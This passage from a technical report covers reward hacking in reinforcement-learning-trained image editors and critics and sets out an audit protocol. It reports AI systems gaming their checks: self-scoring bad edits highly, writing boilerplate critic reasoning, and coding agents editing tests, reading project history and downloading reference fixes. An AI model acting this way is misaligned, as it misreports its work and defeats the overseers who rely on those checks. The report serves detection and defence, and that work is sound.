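Removing either safeguard left the editor worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The agent's scores for its own work still rose, and were nearly perfect when both safeguards were removed. Picture quality also fell, from 8.48 after supervised training to 7.85 with neither safeguard. The drop suggests that the agent was giving high scores to bad edits rather than returning photographs untouched, since an untouched photograph has no new flaws.

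The collapse was visible in the reward. The average share of other attempts that an attempt outscores is exactly one half when no scores tie, and only ties can lower it. In the runs without a safeguard, this average fell, presumably because the self-scores clustered near the top. Builders who use this kind of reward can treat a falling average as a simple warning of collapse.

The last row is the only direct comparison here between joint training and a fixed outside critic. The researchers blame the poor result on the fixed critic, which the editor learned to exploit late in training. That may be right, but the test doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the agent still predicted its own scores and was trained to match them to Gemini's. JarvisEvo also leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *EditScore* and Guo, Wu and colleagues both kept that penalty,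 and their fixed critics worked, so a fixed critic may fail mainly when nothing keeps the editor close to its starting model.

The editor's reasoning can probably still mislead the evaluator, which reads it before scoring the picture. Training adjusts that reasoning, so the editor might learn to earn a higher score for the same picture by describing its work persuasively. A builder could test for this by having the evaluator score the same edits with the reasoning removed.

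### When the critic games its own training

Developers also train critics with reinforcement learning, and a critic can exploit its reward just as an editor can. *IE-Critic-R1* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained to predict people's ratings of edited images. The critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score. Its reward depends on how close the score is to the human rating and on whether the output has the right format, but not on the content of the reasoning.

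When the researchers skipped supervised training and started with reinforcement learning, the critic's reasoning became "short, fixed and useless", which they call reward hacking. The critic could score well without reasoning in words, so writing the same sentences every time did not lower its reward.

To fix this, the critic had a warm start before reinforcement learning. It learned from examples in which GPT-4o had written reasoning to match the human ratings, mixed with others that gave only a score. The table shows the average of two correlations with human ratings.

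| First stage | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not reported | 0.794 |
| Scores only | 0.821 | Not reported |
| Reasoning only | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning and scores | 0.830 | 0.866 |

The critic with useless reasoning still tracked people's ratings fairly well, at 0.794, so a builder who checked only its scores could miss the problem. EditAgent sends the critic's note back with a rejected edit, and a boilerplate note would leave the editor unaware of a smear where the bricks should continue. A critic that is supposed to check several principles in writing would also no longer do so. The builder can detect this with probe images that have known faults, by testing whether each note identifies the fault as well as whether the score is low.

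### Which policy to use

If people can label new edits, the builder should retrain the critic between stages of editor training and freeze it within each stage. Retraining exposes the critic to new shortcuts, and freezing keeps the standard fixed while the editor learns from it. Many of the labels should go to edits that the gate accepted, because that is where all the false acceptances are. The training data should also keep older examples so that the critic doesn't forget earlier failures.

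Without fresh labels, the safer choice is to freeze the critic, keep training short and penalise the editor for moving far from its starting point. The builder can use the current editor to make new controls for the probe set, since rerunning the old images on a frozen critic only repeats the old results, apart from noise. These controls are nearly unchanged edits and wrong edits, so nobody has to label them. If the gate accepts more of them than it did before training, it is time to stop. A builder who has users' own retouches can also retrain the critic, as Wu and colleagues do, while the editor is still clearly worse than the users.

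When the editor and critic share weights during training, the *JarvisEvo* results support using both masking and outside labels. If there are no outside labels, the critic should be a separate frozen copy. In Rubric-CEPR, for example, the critic uses the editor's original features, which training doesn't change. A frozen copy can't change as the editor learns, but it can miss the same errors the editor does. If the base model hardly distinguishes a brick-red patch from real bricks, the editor may keep painting patches and the critic may keep passing them. A person or a critic built on a different model should therefore check a sample of the accepted edits.

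## Checking that a higher pass rate means better images

Suppose training raises a pipeline's pass rate from 50% to 80%. People then examine a sample of accepted edits from each version and find that 90% of the old version's were real improvements, but only 50% of the new version's. Accepted real improvements per attempt have fallen from 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while accepted edits that improve nothing have risen from 0.05 per attempt to 0.40.

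### What a sample of 200 can establish

If people label n randomly chosen accepted edits and a share p of them are real improvements, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to 200 accepted edits from each version. It treats the pass rates as exact because they come from logs of many thousands of attempts.

| | Old version | New version |
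| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 50% | 80% |
| Real improvements among accepted edits | 90% (86% to 94%) | 50% (43% to 57%) |
| Accepted real improvements per attempt | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.40 (0.34 to 0.46) |

The accepted edits have clearly got worse. The fall in real improvements per attempt is less certain, because the interval for the difference, −0.11 to +0.01, includes zero. The builder would need about 570 labelled edits from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. But 200 are enough to rule out the gain that the pass rate suggested. If quality had stayed at 90%, the new version would produce 0.72 real improvements per attempt, which is far above the top of that version's interval.

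These figures leave out good edits that the gate rejected. Reviewing a smaller sample of rejected edits shows whether the editor got worse or the gate is now rejecting more of its good edits.

### The audit in order

#### Hold out requests

Before training, the builder sets aside a few hundred requests with the same mix of edit types that users send. The builder must keep these requests out of the critic's training data and hide them from the agents and the person who chooses the thresholds. Both versions of the pipeline later edit all of the requests.

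Scores from the training judge can rise without any benefit on new tasks. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes 12 settings in which language models trained against frozen judges showed no detectable gain in held-out accuracy. When the same training used the correct reward, one of the two models improved, so the judge was the problem for that model. In image editing, Thawkar and colleagues report that their editor also improved on two further benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and Complex-Edit.

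#### Log four numbers separately

The four measures are the pass rate, the execution score, the consistency score and the size of the change, each broken down by edit type. Zhao and colleagues plotted consistency and execution as separate curves, and their editor's copying appeared as high consistency with poor execution.

The builder can measure the size of the change as the share of the frame that visibly changed, which EditAgent already computes. Xu and colleagues also measure how much of the source's structure survives in edits to the whole frame that should keep its layout. An average can hide outputs that copy the source if the other edits grow larger, so the share of outputs with almost no visible change is also worth logging.

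If a held-out request comes with a known correct result, the source image already provides a baseline. *ADIEE* (2025), a method for training edit scorers, gives a score of zero to any edit that is further from the correct result than the source image is.

#### Score a sample with a judge that training never used

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check used in text training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same outputs. A useful measure is the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects.

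A gap between the two judges that widens during training is a warning sign of reward hacking. A large gap alone is little evidence, since one judge may be stricter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly measures only the rise in wrongly accepted outputs since step 0, so that the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking.

The outside judge can also focus on cases where the reward went up. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects samples where the trained model gets a higher training reward than its earlier version, then uses a judge reserved for evaluation to count how many of those outputs are hacks. An image builder could do the same with requests where the critic scores the new editor higher than the old one.

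An outside judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge and used it to train a language model. A model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for one trained without it. Yet on a general benchmark judged by another model, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the outside judge favored the same style.

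In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the two edits can also change the judge's verdict. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question in the same order. The builder should run both orders, keep the verdicts that agree and report how many pairs that leaves undecided.

#### Have people compare source and output blind

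Raters see the request and two unlabelled images, the source and the output, in random order. They pick the one they would rather receive, or say there is no difference. Then they learn which is the source and judge whether the edit caused unacceptable damage. Raters will usually recognise the source because it still has the sign on it, but they must not know which version of the editor made the output, how the critic scored it or whether it passed. Adding rejected edits and exact copies to the sample keeps raters from assuming that every output passed.

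Published studies use parts of this proposed protocol. *MoI-Bench* (2026) hid model names and judge scores from its annotators. *CAMEO* (2026), a multi-agent editing system, had ten people compare edits blind, allowed ties, and alternated the display order. Random order is safer because raters can learn a fixed pattern.

Each edit needs more than one rater, because people disagree about which edits succeed. *VETO* (2026) had five people rate the same 300 edits, and pairs of raters agreed on whether an edit had succeeded 82.1% of the time on average. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87.0% of the edits, and Qwen on 71.9% of those it could rate. After correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored only 0.60 and Qwen 0.37.

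A model judge can extend a small set of human labels to a larger sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction for the judge's errors, with confidence intervals. In its simplest form, the correction is

real share = (share the judge approves − share of bad edits it approves) / (share of good edits it approves − share of bad edits it approves)

If the judge approves 90% of real improvements and 20% of other edits, it would approve 83% of the old version's accepted edits and 55% of the new version's, a fall of 28 percentage points. Correcting for the judge's errors gives the true fall of 40 points. The two error rates used in the correction have to come from labels on the current editor's outputs.

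#### Read the accepted edits that changed least

The builder sorts the accepted edits of each type by how much of the frame changed and looks at the 50 or so that changed least. This is the quickest way to find copies, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the sample isn't random. It also misses brightened photographs and brick-red patches, which change more of the frame. Looking at the edits on which the critic and the outside judge disagree most should catch some of those.

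The individual steps have some experimental support, much of it from text models. The order, the sample sizes and this last step are based on reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on an image editor.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Each of these patterns can come from trivial editing, but each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
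| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency rises while execution stays flat or falls | Users are sending harder requests | Compare versions on the held-out requests |
| The typical edit changes less of the frame | More requests call for small corrections, or the editor has stopped repainting areas outside the request | Compare within one edit type, and measure change inside the requested region |
| More accepted outputs are near-copies | More source images already satisfy the request | Have people check the sources |
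| The critic's scores rise faster than the outside judge's | The outside judge misses subtle improvements | Have people compare the edits on which they disagree |
| Every output in a group gets the same score | The editor has mastered the request | Look at the images |
| Plans contain fewer steps | The planner has dropped useless steps | Compare the plan with the original request |

A shift in the mix of requests can produce an alarming trend even if the editor stays the same. Suppose small corrections change 2% of the frame and other edits change 30%. If small corrections grow from 20% to 60% of requests, the average share of the frame changed falls from 24.4% to 13.2%.

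Uniform scores can also result from real improvement. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents in *LEGO-RL*. Under one setup, the share of groups with identical rewards grew from 44.7% to 51.4% because the agent solved more tasks in all eight attempts.

A single output seldom shows whether a higher pass rate means better images, so the builder should compare outputs from early and late checkpoints. In six of the deliberately biased runs described above, monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three. An AI agent that compared early outputs with late ones located the start of the hacking in all six, with an average error of 20 training steps.

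### Deciding whether a new version is better

After the audit, the builder has verdicts on the old and new versions for the same held-out requests. Comparing only the two averages ignores this pairing and can hide requests that the old version handled correctly but the new one does not.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) develops an acceptance rule for a related problem. Its agents improve by rewriting their own instruction document, and a gate accepts or rejects each rewrite. The usual gate keeps any rewrite that raises the average validation score. This gate lets through rewrites that make the agent fail tasks it could already do, and it favours rewrites that scored well by chance on a small, noisy test.

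SAGE runs both versions on the same items and ignores those on which they get the same verdict. It counts the wins w, which only the new version solves, and the regressions ℓ, which only the old version solves. It accepts the new version if three conditions hold:

1. w − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins one regression cancels.
2. The wins are unlikely to be luck. If each of the w + ℓ differing items had probability λ/(1 + λ) of being a win, the chance of at least w wins must be below a limit α, such as 5%.
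3. The regressions are no more than a set share τ of the items that the old version solved.

(The paper prints the second condition as "more than w" wins, which would contradict its own statement that the gate abstains when no items differ.)

Suppose 200 held-out requests produce 22 wins and 14 regressions. If a regression counts as much as a win (λ = 1), a lead of 8 or more would arise by luck about 12% of the time, so the builder keeps the old version. With 26 wins and 10 regressions, the chance falls to about 0.6%, and the new version passes the second condition. If each regression counts as much as two wins, that second result has a 30% chance of arising by luck, and the new version fails.

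Across five text benchmarks and four language models, SAGE broke fewer solved items than the usual gate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other. This is partly by design, because its rule rejects rewrites that break solved items. The final scores are better evidence, and they were higher in all 20 settings, by 8.73 points on average. The paired comparison alone contributed 6.20 of those points, and the statistical test added the other 2.53. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, the share of solved items broken by accepted rewrites fell from 36.5% to zero, and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78.

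SAGE requires a yes/no verdict on each item, which suits the question of whether an edit is a real improvement. But if both versions remove the sign and the new one leaves a slightly cleaner wall, the item is a tie, so an editor could improve slightly on every request and never get a win. For graded scores, the researchers suggest a signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each difference, but they haven't tested it, and they haven't tested SAGE on images.

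The rule removes luck from the comparison but does not correct bias in the verdicts. If the training critic gives the verdicts, every unedited photograph it newly accepts counts as a win. The verdicts for this comparison should come from people or from a judge corrected against human labels.

The guarantee also covers only one comparison at a time. If a builder independently tests 20 versions that are no better than the old one, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing the final candidate on fresh held-out requests reduces this problem.

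### What coding agents add

The gate for coding agents is an exact rule. A bug fix earns the reward if the software project's tests pass. Even so, Du and colleagues found ways their agents could earn the reward without doing the work, and they also found faults in the graders. The rates they report are from before they added defences, and their table doesn't give the unit.

| Problem | Rate | Defence |
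| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| The agent reads the project's history, which can contain the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access with a firewall that the agent can't change |
| The grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

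Some edits to test files may be harmless, since programmers often update tests when they fix code. Du and colleagues say their defences cover the failures they observed but aren't guaranteed to protect against others.

The grader should be kept out of the agents' reach in image editing too. An editing agent with file access should not be able to overwrite the stored source image, change the critic's prompt or open a reference edit. The critic also shouldn't receive the agents' claims about their own work. Huang and colleagues falsely told five judges that most evaluators had approved an edit, and every judge raised its ratings for instruction-following, quality and preservation.

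*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further defence that an image pipeline could copy. Each coding submission is graded in a separate environment. A second judge then checks the submissions that passed for reward hacking, and confirmed hacks receive no reward. The second judge checks only passing submissions because any false acceptances will be among them.

Image critics also need auditing, as code graders do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used AI models to attack the tests for 49 coding tasks from a standard benchmark. The tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, compared with 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. A gate that stops a weak editor from cheating may therefore fail against a stronger one, so a builder should repeat the probe tests whenever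 the editor improves substantially.

Those auditors could run each suspicious patch and compare its behaviour with that of the correct patch, but an edited photograph has no equivalent test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research agents, ranks ways to verify a result, with executable tests near the top and human judgement and model opinion in the bottom band. An image pipeline relies mostly on human judgement and model opinion, which is a good reason to combine several checks.

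### What to do when the audit finds gaming

The table gives the response in order, with the support for each step.

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Stop training, and stop delivering edits from the affected version | Reasoning |
| Return to a checkpoint from before the problem began | Published advice and reasoning |
| Add the exploited edits to the probe set | Reasoning |
| Repair the critic or the reward | Experiments with images and code |
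| Retest before resuming | Experiments with code |

The first step is to stop training, because every further update can reinforce the exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples, but does not test this advice. The last clean checkpoint can be hard to identify because hacking can grow gradually. In one run by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the estimated start of hacking ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the earliest estimate and run the audit on it too.

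If the gate also selects training data, the builder has to remove the edits that exploited the critic from the dataset, or the next version will learn them again. The builder should use only some of these edits to repair the critic and keep the rest for the retest. Otherwise a critic that has memorised a few brick-red patches could appear to recognise all of them.

The right fix depends on what went wrong. If the critic scored the untouched photograph correctly but the reward formula still favoured it, as in Zhao and colleagues' case, the formula needs changing. If the critic accepted a brick-red patch as bricks, the critic needs better evidence or new training examples.

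Experiments with code suggest that a model can recover from reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained a model that had already learned to hack and subtracted a fixed penalty whenever a detector caught it hacking. The true reward recovered and kept improving. On a separate set of programming problems, a larger penalty cut the rate of hacking from 38% to 15%. Filtering the hacks out of the examples used before reinforcement learning kept hacking near zero throughout. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that training examples built from its own model's hacking cases improved the model's behaviour, but does not separate their effect from that of the rest of training.

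Both remedies in *Countdown-Code* depend on knowing which outputs are hacks. A penalty for exact copies is easy to apply, but the editor can avoid it by slightly brightening the image, which also satisfies a minimum-change rule. The new controls should therefore include variations on the exploit that the editor hasn't produced yet.

Retesting matters because repairs often break something else. In the audit of coding tasks, 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote to block an exploit also rejected the correct patch. An image critic could similarly learn to reject every small edit, including the clean removal of a tiny plaque. The retest should therefore include the valid edits from the probe set as well as the exploited ones, and training should resume only if the critic still accepts the valid edits.
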